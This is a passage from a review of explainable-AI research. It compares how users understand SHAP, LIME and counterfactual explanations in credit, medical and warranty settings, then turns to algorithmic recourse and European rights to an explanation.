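One of the film reviews shows how LIME can fail in the same way. The model classified a sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive. Replacing three words, including "human" with "devoid", changed the classification to negative. LIME's explanation of the original sentence listed all three replaced words but gave each a weight below 0.04, while the starting value was 0.91. A student who read those numbers correctly would have expected the classification to stay positive. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers about this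 sentence were right.

The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the model had produced its output. On census data, LIME scored highest, at 5.36, and raised accuracy the most. The Composite explanation came second, at 5.10, but raised accuracy by a third of a percentage point. When Hase and Bansal compared individual ratings with individual answers, they found no sign that students did better with the explanations they rated more highly. On film reviews, for instance, they estimated that an explanation rated 5 instead of 4 would change the chance of a correct prediction by between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

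## Detail and presentation: how much to show and in what form

Designers of explanations often assume that experts need more detail than lay users, and this assumption also affects which method they choose. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) describes SHAP explanations as more complex than LIME's and therefore harder to understand, and notes that many applications of SHAP target AI experts.

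"More detail" can mean several things. A bank could tell a refused applicant more about the application, such as which data it holds and how those data compare with other people's. It could say more about the model, such as how much each feature counts or the exact rule for approval. It could also give the same information more precisely, stating income's contribution as "−40" instead of saying "mainly your income". A reader may benefit from one kind of detail and do worse with another.

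### Telling credit applicants more

In February 2025, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *Credit where credit is due*, in which Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues describe an experiment with 8,860 UK adults. The researchers compared four explanations of their own, all of which used tables and simple language. They did not test SHAP, LIME or counterfactual explanations by name.

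| Explanation | What it contained |
|---|---|
| Data | all the data available to the algorithm, with the source of each item and the average for past applicants |
| Features | only the items the algorithm had considered, with the importance of each and whether it had raised or lowered the chance of approval |
| Combination | the same items as the features explanation, with importance, direction, sources and averages |
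| Combination with rule | the combination, plus the exact rule the algorithm had applied |

In one sense, the features explanation had the least detail. According to the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), the data explanation for one of the refusals had six rows, from debt collection accounts to annual income, while the features explanation had one, on the applicant's four debt collection accounts. The features explanation contained less about the application than the data explanation did, but more about the algorithm.

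Each participant read five decisions on credit card applications, imagined being the applicant, and chose whether to accept or challenge each decision. They knew that an algorithm had helped make the decisions and could make mistakes, and they earned money for correct answers. Everyone saw the same applicants and decisions. Only the explanation differed, and each participant was randomly assigned one of the four.

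Two of the decisions were correct and three were mistaken refusals. In one refusal, the algorithm used wrong data. The explanation mentioned a debt collection account, but the applicant's profile showed none. In another, it relied only on debt collection accounts, despite an income of £180,000. In the third, it left out relevant information, including an income of £280,000.

The next table gives the percentage of correct judgements with the data explanation. The other columns show how many percentage points higher or lower it was with each other explanation.

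| Decision | Data | Features | Combination | Combination with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal based on one feature only | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal that ignored relevant features | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |

On average, people judged worse when they knew more about how the algorithm worked, but that average depends on the mix of errors. With the features explanation and the plain combination, slightly more people caught the wrong data, but far fewer challenged the two refusals caused by the algorithm's faulty logic. At a lender whose mistakes came mostly from bad data, the features explanation would have led to slightly better judgments.

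The differences grow if a challenge counts only when the person also gave the right reason. Participants picked reasons from a list, and the FCA's annex gives the share of challengers who picked the right one. Combined with the challenge rates, these shares imply that about 63% of people with the data explanation both challenged the wrong data and identified the error, compared with 75% of those with the features explanation. For the refusal that ignored relevant features, the figures are about 31% with the data explanation and 16% with the features explanation.

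The features explanation did contain a clue to that last error. Its table left out income, which the applicant's profile gave as £280,000, so a careful reader could have concluded that the algorithm had ignored it. The data explanation listed the applicant's income next to the average for past applicants, about £43,000. Seeing the two figures side by side may have made people doubt the refusal more than the omission did.

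People who read about the algorithm's workings were better at naming its most important feature, as one would expect, because only their explanations included it. With the data explanation, 67% could name it, and the share was 16 to 18 points higher in the other groups. The share who felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision was 72% with the data explanation and 4 to 6 points higher in the other groups. The share who thought they had enough information was 62% with the data explanation and 12 to 16 points higher in the others. A bank that chose between these explanations by surveying its customers would probably pick one that made them worse at noticing a faulty rule.

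Belton and colleagues suggest two hypotheses. The first is that errors are easier to notice when people have fewer items to check. This would explain why the data explanation, which had the most items, did slightly worse on wrong data. It also agrees with a 2021 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which extra information made it harder for people to detect a model's mistakes. The second hypothesis, about confirmatory information, is that people who know how the algorithm decides may check whether it followed its own logic and never ask whether the logic is sound.

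The effect of the exact rule fits the second hypothesis. Adding it to the combination lowered the share of people who challenged mistaken refusals by 2 percentage points when the data was wrong, 12 when the decision relied on one feature and 5 when it ignored features. It made no clear difference to how many people challenged correct decisions. Suppose the bank in the loan example tells the refused applicant, who has no stable income, "We approve anyone with a stable income." The applicant can see that the bank followed its rule, and may not ask whether the rule should also consider savings.

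Belton and colleagues did not design the experiment to test either hypothesis. They also note that the advantage of a short table could disappear if an algorithm used many features, because the features explanation would be long too. Anyone could verify the wrong data by comparing two numbers, but the right answers for the other two errors came from the researchers' own simplified prediction of who would miss a payment. Some participants may have thought it reasonable to refuse credit over recent debts, whatever the applicant's income. That could explain why scores were lower on these refusals, but not why they differed between explanations.

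The features explanation resembles a SHAP or LIME explanation with words in place of numbers, so the results are a reason for caution about showing feature attributions to lay users. They are less informative about counterfactuals, because the participants' task was to find mistakes. A reader can often work out from an exact rule what would have to change, so the same rule might have helped participants if they had wanted to know how to get approved.

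### What experts find missing

In *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025), nine specialists in European data protection law filled in questionnaires about explanations of a refused loan, and six gave interviews. They acted as a bank's legal adviser and judged explanations meant for an average customer. Everyone saw a global SHAP chart and two of three local explanations: SHAP charts, a table of counterfactuals from DiCE, or a pair of rules from a method called LORE. One LORE rule describes why the model made its decision, and the other describes what would have led to a different one.

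The experts found the explanations hard to understand and also short of information. The explanations may have contained the wrong information for these readers, rather than simply too much or too little. The experts said the global SHAP chart lacked any reference to the customer's own case, and one asked about the data used to train the model and the final percentage that made someone high-risk. They also wanted to know how the DiCE counterfactuals had been selected. In two interviews, experts argued for a justification, meaning a reason why the bank's way of deciding was lawful. Reporting SHAP values or counterfactuals more precisely would not provide that reason.

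Legal knowledge did little to help participants understand the charts. One participant called the local SHAP charts "too difficult for me", and another recommended plain written text for the average consumer. Interviewees generally preferred text combined with plots. Only four people assessed LORE, and their opinions ranged from "hardly helpful" to clearer than the other explanations.

These views come from only a few experts, who mixed what they needed themselves with what they thought a customer would need. They also judged the explanations in much the same way whether the refusal was correct or mistaken, so their answers cannot show which explanation would help a customer notice a mistake, as participants had to do in the FCA's experiment.

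One of the legal experts suggested presenting information in layers, so that readers could click for more. State and colleagues recommend this to ease the conflict between completeness and clarity. Some clinicians made a similar proposal in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, where healthcare professionals who treat heart disease commented on SHAP, counterfactuals and rules from the Anchors method. Eight wanted several types of explanation together. Most agreed that SHAP gave an excellent quick overview, which was often enough, and that counterfactuals should be available when a prediction seemed uncertain. One wanted SHAP to appear by default, with counterfactuals a click away.

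The clinicians assigned SHAP to routine follow-ups and counterfactuals to harder decisions. This does not fully match the table by Alkhateeb and Solaiman, which rates counterfactuals above SHAP for domain experts. On the clinicians' view, the amount of detail a doctor needs depends on the case, which a rating by user group cannot show.

Layered explanations only help readers who open the layers. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* describes a hospital system that let nurses view SHAP explanations of their work schedules. After an hour's training, 82 of 156 nurses viewed the explanations regularly. The researchers consider this a high rate for an optional feature, but almost half of the nurses did not look regularly. Nurses who looked more often were also more satisfied, though satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look. The researchers did not test whether nurses interpreted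 the explanations correctly.

The first layer of an explanation must not mislead someone who reads no further. If the bank told the applicant "Income and savings both lowered your score" and put the pass mark behind a link, an applicant who never clicked it could spend a year saving and still fall short. "You would have needed a stable income" would be a better first layer for this applicant, with the SHAP values underneath for anyone who wants them.

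### Separating the method from its presentation

An explanation method determines what the software calculates, and its presentation determines which results people see, in what order, and in what words or pictures. Ratings of explanation methods often don't separate the two. For example, Alkhateeb and Solaiman gave LIME a "low" rating for lay users, which fits a chart of raw weights better than the rewritten version with icons that they plan to show those users.

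Rewording an explanation can make it easier to read, but it doesn't change the question the explanation answers. Suppose LIME with a narrow neighbourhood gives the refused applicant weights of 30 for income and 20 for savings. A designer can turn these into "A stable income would have helped you most, and savings would also have helped." This is easier to read than two numbers, but the applicant can't work out from it that savings alone would not have been enough. The designer could add that only by using the applicant's score and the pass mark, neither of which is in LIME's weights.

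#### One set of SHAP values in four designs

Researchers can find out how much presentation matters by keeping the calculation the same and varying the display. Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, a study at the car maker BMW, which funded the work and employed two of the researchers. BMW sometimes contributes to repairs that its warranty does not cover. A model recommends what percentage of the cost to pay, and human assessors decide.

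Haas and colleagues first asked 36 people (16 assessors, 12 technical staff, and 8 managers, auditors and business specialists) which kinds of explanation would be useful. The typical answer was "agree" for almost every method, including counterfactuals. For local feature importance, the kind of explanation SHAP gives, technical staff and managers typically answered "strongly agree", while the assessors, who would use it in their daily work, only agreed. The researchers suspect that many participants had not fully understood how the methods differed, which makes the approval of almost every method hard to interpret.

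They then chose SHAP and presented its values in four designs.

- **Simple text** listed the features that had most raised or lowered the recommended payment.
- **Text with decision logic** weighed the features for a payment against those against it, and compared the model's recommendation with the amount the dealer had requested.
- **A force plot** showed each feature as an arrow pushing the recommendation up or down from the average.
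- **A decision plot** combined descriptions of the features with a line that traced their effects from the average to the final recommendation.

In a second survey, Haas and colleagues asked 23 people which of four options they liked best. About half chose the text with decision logic, as did nearly two-thirds of the assessors, compared with the quarter expected if all four were equally popular. The margins of error are wide, at about 19 and 25 percentage points respectively, but even the low end of each range is above a quarter.

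The assessors, who were domain experts, preferred a text design that left out most of the numbers. It ranked the most influential features without showing how large their effects were, and covered only roughly the top and bottom 15% of the model's 26 features. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that experts want as much detail as possible. However, the text was also the only design that included the comparison with the dealer's request. Assessors have to respond to that request, so they may have preferred the design as much for this comparison as for its use of text.

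Another reason to keep the list short is that the lower rankings are less stable. Haas and colleagues made small changes to 100 cases, such as adding a month to a car's age, and recalculated the SHAP values. The two most important features stayed the same in at least 96% of cases, but the top five changed in about half. An expert who studied the fourth and fifth features would often be reading meaning into an order that a trivial change to the case could alter.

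Managers also preferred explanations of individual cases, although the researchers had expected them to want an overview of the whole model. All groups said the explanations increased their trust and would help them work faster. The survey did not measure whether they made better decisions or worked faster.

#### Text, charts and sentences

A second experiment, reported in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), varied both the method and the format. It compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a simpler method that removes one feature at a time and records how the output changes. Members of the public represented patients, and medical students represented healthcare staff. Participants felt that they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more, but when the researchers took format into account, the only remaining difference was between Occlusion-1 as text and SHAP as a chart.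 The researchers concluded that a preference for text probably explained the result, and that format often mattered more than content.

Many comparisons of SHAP with counterfactuals mix the effect of the method with that of the format, because SHAP usually comes as a chart and a counterfactual as a sentence. The "high" rating of counterfactuals for lay users may partly be due to the sentence format. The legal experts' response suggests this, since they saw DiCE's counterfactuals in a table and most of them considered these unclear for an average consumer. A fairer test would put both explanations into sentences, for example "Compared with an applicant who has both, you lost 40 points for income and 30 for savings" and "With a stable income, you would have got the loan."

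Some of the complaints practitioners made in 2023 about SHAP's charts also concern presentation. A designer could keep a chart's scale the same from case to case without changing the Shapley values.

### Adding an interpretation for clinicians

Hospitals can also keep the SHAP chart and add an explanation in medical terms. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested this with clinicians using a system that advises on treatment decisions. They accepted its advice more readily when a clinical explanation accompanied the SHAP chart than when they saw the result alone or with only the chart. Clinicians who accepted the advice more readily also tended to report more trust and satisfaction and to find the system easier to use.

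The finding supports giving domain experts an interpretation in their own terms, which is close to what the legal experts asked for. But a clinical explanation can include medical knowledge that SHAP values do not contain, such as why an abnormal test result puts a patient at risk. The finding therefore does not show how much of the effect came from this extra content and how much from the presentation.

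Greater acceptance can be harmful when the system's advice is wrong, because a convincing medical explanation could lead a clinician to follow it. The FCA's participants felt better equipped when they had more information, but they were less likely to challenge a refusal based on faulty logic. To judge the benefit for patients, researchers would need to count how often clinicians accepted bad advice as well as good.

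### Language models as writers

A hospital or bank with thousands of cases cannot write these texts by hand, so researchers have begun to use language models to turn the output of SHAP and similar methods into prose.

*ProfileXAI* describes a system that adapts explanations to three kinds of reader. For each case, it runs SHAP, LIME and Anchors and selects one explanation using quality measures. It then retrieves relevant passages from medical articles, and a language model writes the explanation. Machine-learning engineers get technical details and raw output, domain experts get the terms of their field, and non-technical users get everyday language with examples. Readers can ask follow-up questions in a chat.

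The researchers measured satisfaction with all three methods on two medical data sets, one on heart disease and the other on the return of thyroid cancer. They used a language model to simulate the readers, with no human participants. For 200 cases from each data set, the model answered seven questions about each explanation on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows its average scores, with heart disease first and thyroid cancer second.

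| Method | Machine-learning engineer | Domain expert | Non-technical user | All profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 3.8, 4.1 | 4.0, 3.9 | 3.8, 4.1 | 3.9, 4.1 |
| LIME | 3.8, 4.0 | 3.6, 3.7 | 3.8, 4.1 | 3.7, 3.9 |
| Anchors | 3.5, 3.8 | 3.8, 3.7 | 3.9, 3.8 | 3.7, 3.8 |

SHAP had the highest average on both data sets, but its lead over LIME came almost entirely from the simulated domain experts. Among the simulated lay users, the two methods tied on both data sets, which conflicts with the usual view that SHAP is too complex for lay readers. A likely reason is that these users read an everyday-language text that a model had written from SHAP values, instead of a SHAP chart.

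The differences between profiles were also small, but each profile had its own version of the text, so the scores cannot show whether the three kinds of reader would like the same explanation equally well. Tailoring may have removed differences between the readers' scores, or the language model may have scored fluent prose highly whatever role it was given. The researchers plan to check the scores with human participants.

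In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read reports explaining how a model had classified heartbeats. A separate language model had written the reports from SHAP values. Eleven of the cardiologists agreed that the reports increased their trust in the prediction, and nine would have been comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. Eleven found the explanation of a normal heartbeat plausible, and ten found the explanation of an abnormal one clear.

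These ratings show that the cardiologists liked the reports, but not that the reports matched the SHAP values. A language model has learned about heartbeats from medical texts, so it could write a plausible account of an abnormal one even if the classifier had relied on something else. The cardiologists could judge whether the reports were medically sound, but to confirm that they matched the SHAP values, they would have had to compare each statement with the SHAP output.

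*ProfileXAI* cites a 2025 survey that found that explanations written by language models still have problems with coherence and factual accuracy. It also mentions a training method that made such explanations about 10% more logically consistent.

Checking the numbers, however carefully, would miss some errors. Suppose a language model receives the refused applicant's score of 20, the pass mark of 50, and SHAP values of −40 for income and −30 for savings. It writes: "Building up savings would add 30 points to your score, which is enough for approval." Every figure matches its input, and the addition is correct. But savings would add only 20 points, and the bank would refuse the applicant again. To catch the mistake, the bank would have to run its scoring model on the same applicant with savings, the kind of calculation a counterfactual search does from the start.

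## User control: changing the outcome and steering the explanation

User control can mean being able to get a different decision or being able to steer the explanation. A rejected loan applicant might get a different decision by finding a stable job and applying again, or steer the explanation by asking the bank to suggest only changes that fit their circumstances.

An explanation can help people change the outcome without letting them steer the explanation, and vice versa. A letter that reads "If you had had a stable income, you would have got the loan" shows the applicant what to change, but the applicant can't ask it a further question. An interactive SHAP chart might let the same applicant switch between baselines, but the resulting numbers would not show what leads to approval. Alkhateeb and Solaiman list user control among their criteria but do not distinguish between these two kinds.

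| Reader | Control over the outcome | Control over the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | change the model | choose the baseline, the neighbourhood or the output to explain |
| Domain expert | accept or override a recommendation | ask about other cases, or open a more detailed layer |
| Lay user | change their circumstances, or contest the decision | set limits on the suggested changes, or compare several options |

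Developers can control the outcome without an explanation, because they can run the model on any input and change the model itself. They still need to know where to intervene, and counterfactuals can indicate this. Ustun and colleagues found a feature worth replacing, the record of any past default, by counting the customers who had no way to get approved.

A loan officer or doctor usually can't change the model but may be allowed to overrule it. A counterfactual can help them decide whether to do so by showing how close a case is to a different result. A doctor who learns that a slightly lower blood pressure reading would have reversed the advice has a good reason to measure again. But the counterfactual doesn't show which of the two recommendations is right. And if a bank requires its officers to follow the score, no explanation will give them control over the outcome.

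Lay users can change their circumstances or contest the decision, and they need different information for each. If a bank recorded an applicant's two part-time jobs as no stable income, a counterfactual about income is useful to the applicant because it mentions the feature the bank got wrong. It is much less useful to someone who wants to argue that savings should count for more, because it doesn't mention savings.

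*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) connects this difference with US credit law. US lenders must send refused applicants a notice giving the principal reasons, in practice no more than four, such as "length of employment". Official guidance suggests that lenders can find these reasons by looking for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for people who only just passed or for all applicants. In the loan example, people who only just pass have a stable income and no savings, so the first comparison gives income as the only reason, while the second adds savings. SHAP gave the same answers with the corresponding baselines.

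Principal reasons are therefore closer to feature attributions than to counterfactuals. Barocas and colleagues see principal reasons as a justification, which a person deserves even if it has no practical use. They see counterfactuals as guidance for next time, and a refused applicant may well want both kinds of explanation.

### Four premises behind counterfactual advice

The case for giving lay users counterfactuals depends on four premises:

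1. The explanation names a change.
2. The person can make that change.
3. Making it would alter the bank's real decision.
4. The bank will still use the same model when the person applies again.

They all hold in simple cases. Someone who learns that having one credit card fewer would have led to approval can cancel a card and reapply within days. They are less likely to hold when the change takes longer or is less direct.

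#### From features to actions

A counterfactual specifies a change in a feature, but the person has to work out how to make it. "Increase your income" could mean finding a new job, asking for a raise or working longer hours.

The search for the nearest counterfactual doesn't account for how much time and effort each suggested change takes. Barocas and colleagues imagine someone who could get credit either by earning $5,000 more or by staying six more months in the same job. If getting a raise would take six months of gruelling work, it makes more sense to wait. Someone who needs the money now and can move to a better-paid job straight away would rather hear about income.

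A lender's data may affect whether a counterfactual explanation suggests a higher income or longer employment, because the usual distance measures scale each feature by how much it varies between people. One lender's data might make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year of employment, while another's might make it $10,000. The two lenders could then give the same person different advice for reasons unrelated to that person's life.

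#### Changes that a person cannot make

Ustun and colleagues' method rules out changes to fixed features, but it is harder to account for changes that are easy for one person and very hard for another, or that conflict with a person's other plans. Barocas and colleagues give the example of someone about to change jobs for better health insurance, who is unlikely to stay just because a lender's explanation recommends more time in the current job.

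Leaving out fixed features can also hide their effect on the outcome. Suppose the bank's model took 30 points off for anyone over 60. An applicant of 65 with a stable income and no savings would score 20 and be refused, while a younger person with the same record would score 50 and get the loan. Savings would raise the older applicant's score to 60, so "If you had had savings, you would have got the loan" is true and suggests something the applicant can do, but it hides the age penalty. SHAP with the younger person as the baseline would give −30 for age and 0 for the other features.

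Barocas and colleagues warn that an explanation limited to what people can change may conceal that a decision depended largely on race, and lead them to believe that the result was up to them. Applicants who want to contest a decision need above all to know about the features they cannot change.

#### Linked features and their causes

A counterfactual changes some features and holds the rest constant, but people's actions often change several at once. Suppose a lender considers income and length of employment, and advises an applicant to earn more. Moving to a better-paid job resets length of employment to zero, so the applicant may meet the income target and still be refused. Waiting for a raise increases both, so a smaller raise than the lender stated might be enough. If the explanation leaves out length of employment, the applicant won't know from it that changing jobs could be a mistake.

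Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) show in *Algorithmic Recourse* how such links change the advice. The person in their example earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The model adds the salary to five times the bank balance and approves anyone whose total is at least $225,000, but this person's total is $200,000. Counterfactuals would suggest a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise of only $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, which the model counts five times. The total then rises by $25,000, exactly the amount needed.

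Changing one feature can also affect others in ways that cancel the benefit. Karimi and colleagues describe farmers who learn that their rice would yield more on higher ground. If moving 100 metres up makes the field 1°C colder, the yield may not improve. The researchers prove that acting on a counterfactual is certain to produce the situation it describes only if the features the person changes do not affect any others.

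Their alternative is to search for actions instead of feature values:

minimise cost(A; x), subject to h(x_A) ≠ h(x)

Here x is the person's current data, h is the model's decision, A is a set of actions, and x_A is the person's data after those actions have had all their effects. Computing x_A requires a causal model, a set of equations that describe how each feature depends on the others.

A bank rarely has a causal model, and a wrong one can do harm. If the person in the example gets the $10,000 raise but spends it all, the total comes to $210,000 and the bank refuses again. The plain counterfactual, a salary of $100,000, would have worked without extra saving. It requires a larger raise but relies on fewer assumptions about the person's behaviour.

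According to *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers have proved that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. However, another method finds actions that will succeed with high probability, using only knowledge of which features affect which others, not the exact equations. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) likewise bases what a system can recommend on how much causal knowledge is available. A careful bank would therefore tell applicants how likely a change is to work and what must stay the same in the meantime.

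#### Models that change

Finding a stable job may take a year, and lenders routinely retrain their models. Suppose the bank raises its pass mark from 50 to 60 during that year. The counterfactual was correct when the bank issued it, but the applicant who returns with a stable income, as advised, scores 50 and is refused again.

Counterfactuals may even help cause such changes to the model. If many borrowers follow the same advice, the data shift and the lender has to retrain the model. Some people may also change a feature without becoming more likely to repay, which gives the lender another reason to revise it.

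Wachter and colleagues proposed that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise that anyone who makes the stated change will get the loan, even if the model has since changed. This would protect the applicant, but the lender would bear the added risk if, for example, a recession had made defaults more likely. An expiry date on the promise would divide the risk between them. The next section covers a related problem, counterfactuals that stop working after small changes to the model.

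Even if the model stays the same, people may not reach the exact values a counterfactual specifies. A model might favour borrowers who have spent two to four years in their job over those with five or more, so someone who waits too long loses the benefit. The counterfactuals Ignatiev and colleagues developed deal with this problem for a fixed model by covering a range of inputs.

A counterfactual may also target the wrong outcome. Lenders set interest rates as well as approving or refusing loans, and the change that leads to an expensive loan may be quite different from the one that leads to a cheap loan. Barocas and colleagues point out that a borrower who sees only the counterfactual for the expensive loan may conclude that no better rate is available.

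### Which changes people prefer

If several changes would work, most methods show the one closest to the person's present data, on the assumption that a small change in the data is easy to make. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether people agree.

In a pilot study, 20 online workers imagined themselves as refused loan applicants in 20 scenarios and chose between two counterfactuals in each. The first was closer to the applicant's data by the ordinary measure, proximity. The second was closer by a measure that gave extra weight to features the researchers considered hard to change. People chose the first in 63.81% of cases.

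Choudhury and colleagues present this as a weakness of proximity, and it is, since chance alone would match 50% of choices. But their own idea of what is difficult matched only about 36%. They had also selected pairs on which the two measures disagreed, so the result for proximity does not show how often it agrees with people's choices in general.

The participants' comments help explain the result. One would rather have moved from a private-sector job to a government job than borrowed less, which the researchers had not expected. Participants also disagreed about how easy a credit score is to change, with one considering it the second-easiest of five features and another the hardest.

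In the main study, 41 people each completed two video interviews of about an hour. In the first, they made 25 choices between pairs of counterfactuals, from which the researchers estimated how hard each person found it to change each feature. In the second, they made 15 new choices between the option with the best proximity and one that was closer when features were weighted by that person's estimates. They chose the personalised option 80.2% of the time. Since the estimates came from a different session, this is good evidence that people have fairly stable preferences that a bank could learn by asking.

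The interviewers also tested how large a change people would accept. If someone accepted a rise in monthly income from $5,000 to $5,500, the interviewers asked about $6,000, then $6,500, until the person refused or switched to the alternative. One participant ruled out any increase above 20% because it would mean changing jobs. Whether the target was a round number made no difference.

Choudhury and colleagues used these results to build a two-stage model of how people choose. The model first discards any option that exceeds one of the person's limits, then picks the closest remaining option according to the person's own weights.

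Suppose the bank in the loan example lowered its pass mark to 40, so that either a stable income or savings would be enough. The two options are equally close by the proximity measure. If an applicant found getting a stable income three times as hard as saving, the model would pick savings. If the applicant could not work at all, the model would discard the income option before comparing the two.

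Choudhury and colleagues report that their model predicted people's choices with 84.37% accuracy, or 27 out of 32. The interviews about limits covered 369 scenarios, but the researchers counted only the 32 in which the participant found both options acceptable. The discarding stage removed no options in those 32, so the result reflects only the personal weights. With so few choices, the true accuracy could plausibly lie between about 68% and 93%. The researchers also acknowledge that they designed the model using the same data. The 80.2% figure is firmer because it is based on about 600 choices. In both cases, people said what they would prefer but did not have to carry out the change.

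#### Standard metrics and people's ratings

Researchers who develop counterfactual methods usually compare them using mathematical metrics, without asking people to rate the explanations. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compares seven of these metrics with ratings from 167 people recruited online. The participants rated 85 counterfactuals for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction, and each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. The explanations came from models that classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, estimated obesity levels and predicted heart disease.

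Across all 85 explanations, only one metric, the trust score, had a clear relationship with the combined ratings. It measures how much closer the counterfactual is to known cases with the new result than to other cases. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.307, so it accounts for about 9% of their variation. The correlations for the other six metrics, including proximity and the number of changed features, were all between −0.1 and 0.1.

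The results differed between the three subjects, which the overall figures don't show. For mushrooms, several metrics correlated moderately to strongly with satisfaction, and Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes. For obesity, they conclude that people preferred fuller explanations. For heart disease, they found no clear pattern.

The direction of these preferences is uncertain. The rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and Liedeker and colleagues do not mention reversing it before calculating the correlations. If they did not reverse it, the preferences would be the opposite of those they describe. The finding that no metric works for all three subjects would still hold.

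Combining the metrics helped little. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with several kinds of prediction model, and most predicted the ratings worse than guessing the average each time. The example they report in detail is satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, where the best combination accounted for a third of the variation. The study had only 25 to 30 explanations per subject, so it could reliably detect only strong relationships and may have missed weaker ones.

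These ratings measure how good an explanation seems, not whether it gives users control. For example, nobody can act on a counterfactual that changes a mushroom's smell. Liedeker and colleagues suggest that future studies examine actionability. Their findings and the loan results together mean that a high score on the usual metrics is poor evidence that a counterfactual method suits lay users.

### Letting people choose

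If preferences differ this much, a bank could show people several counterfactuals and let them decide. Clara Bove and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users*, with 112 participants and a loan scenario. People who saw several counterfactuals answered more comprehension questions correctly and were more satisfied than people who saw one. The researchers also added features for comparing the examples, but the evidence that these helped was weaker and came mainly from participants' written comments.

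Interaction does not always improve understanding. In an earlier experiment with 80 people and an insurance scenario, Bove and colleagues (2022) let some participants explore feature attributions. This made them more satisfied but had no clear effect on how well they understood. Kaur and colleagues (2024) likewise found that machine-learning practitioners did no better with interactive tools than with fixed charts. Interaction may help more when it answers a question the person has. An applicant who asks "What if I only build up savings?" and is told "You would score 40 and be refused" learns something that changing the baseline of a SHAP chart would not show.

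Interaction also partly addresses what Barocas and colleagues call the autonomy paradox. To work out which changes suit an applicant, a bank would need to know about their health, family and plans. Collecting this information to respect their autonomy would invade their privacy, which is itself part of autonomy. A form on which applicants can tick "I cannot change my employment" without giving a reason avoids most of the intrusion. However, applicants may not be able to put all their constraints into words. Choudhury and colleagues drew these out through patient questioning in one-to-one interviews, which few banks would offer.

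An applicant who sees only the explanations the bank selects has to trust the bank to choose them in good faith. Barocas and colleagues warn that lenders could choose them in their own interest. But letting applicants explore more also reveals more of the model. In the loan example, three questions would reveal the score of every other kind of applicant. A lender that regards its model as a trade secret will therefore want to limit the questions, and how far it may do so depends partly on the law.

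### The right to an explanation in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2023 that producing a credit score counts as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score to make the final decision.

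*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, Case C-203/22, 27 February 2025) sets out what the information given about an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

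The court ruled that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show her which of her data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The explanation is mainly meant to let people express their view and contest the decision, so what the court required is closer to a justification than to advice about the next application.

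One paragraph of the judgment describes counterfactuals without naming them. The court wrote that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent "a variation in the personal data taken into account" would have changed the result. This is encouraging for counterfactuals, but it is not a general approval, because it leaves the decision to the national court and concerns the kind of profiling in this case.

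A single counterfactual might also fail the court's other test. "If you had had a stable income, you would have got the loan" doesn't show the applicant that the bank also used savings. A safer explanation would be: "We used your income and your savings. With a stable income you would have got the loan. Savings alone would not have been enough." For a model with dozens of features, the bank could list the data it used and give several variations. A SHAP chart would show the features, but not how changing them would alter the decision.

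An applicant who suspects an error in the bank's records would also need to see the records. The court treated this as a separate part of the right of access, so the person with two part-time jobs could ask for both the explanation and the "no stable income" entry.

According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person affected may see. The judgment rules out national laws that always deny access when a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision did.

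#### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems affects them significantly and, in their view, harmfully. They can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision does not have to be fully automated, so the right could cover a refusal by a loan officer who had considered the system's score. A counterfactual about the score would not be enough on its own, because it doesn't show how the score affected the officer's decision.

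The status of this right is currently unclear. *Article 86* was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of the Act's rules for high-risk systems. *EU AI Act* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Shumaker, lists credit scoring among the affected uses, for which the new date is 2 December 2027.

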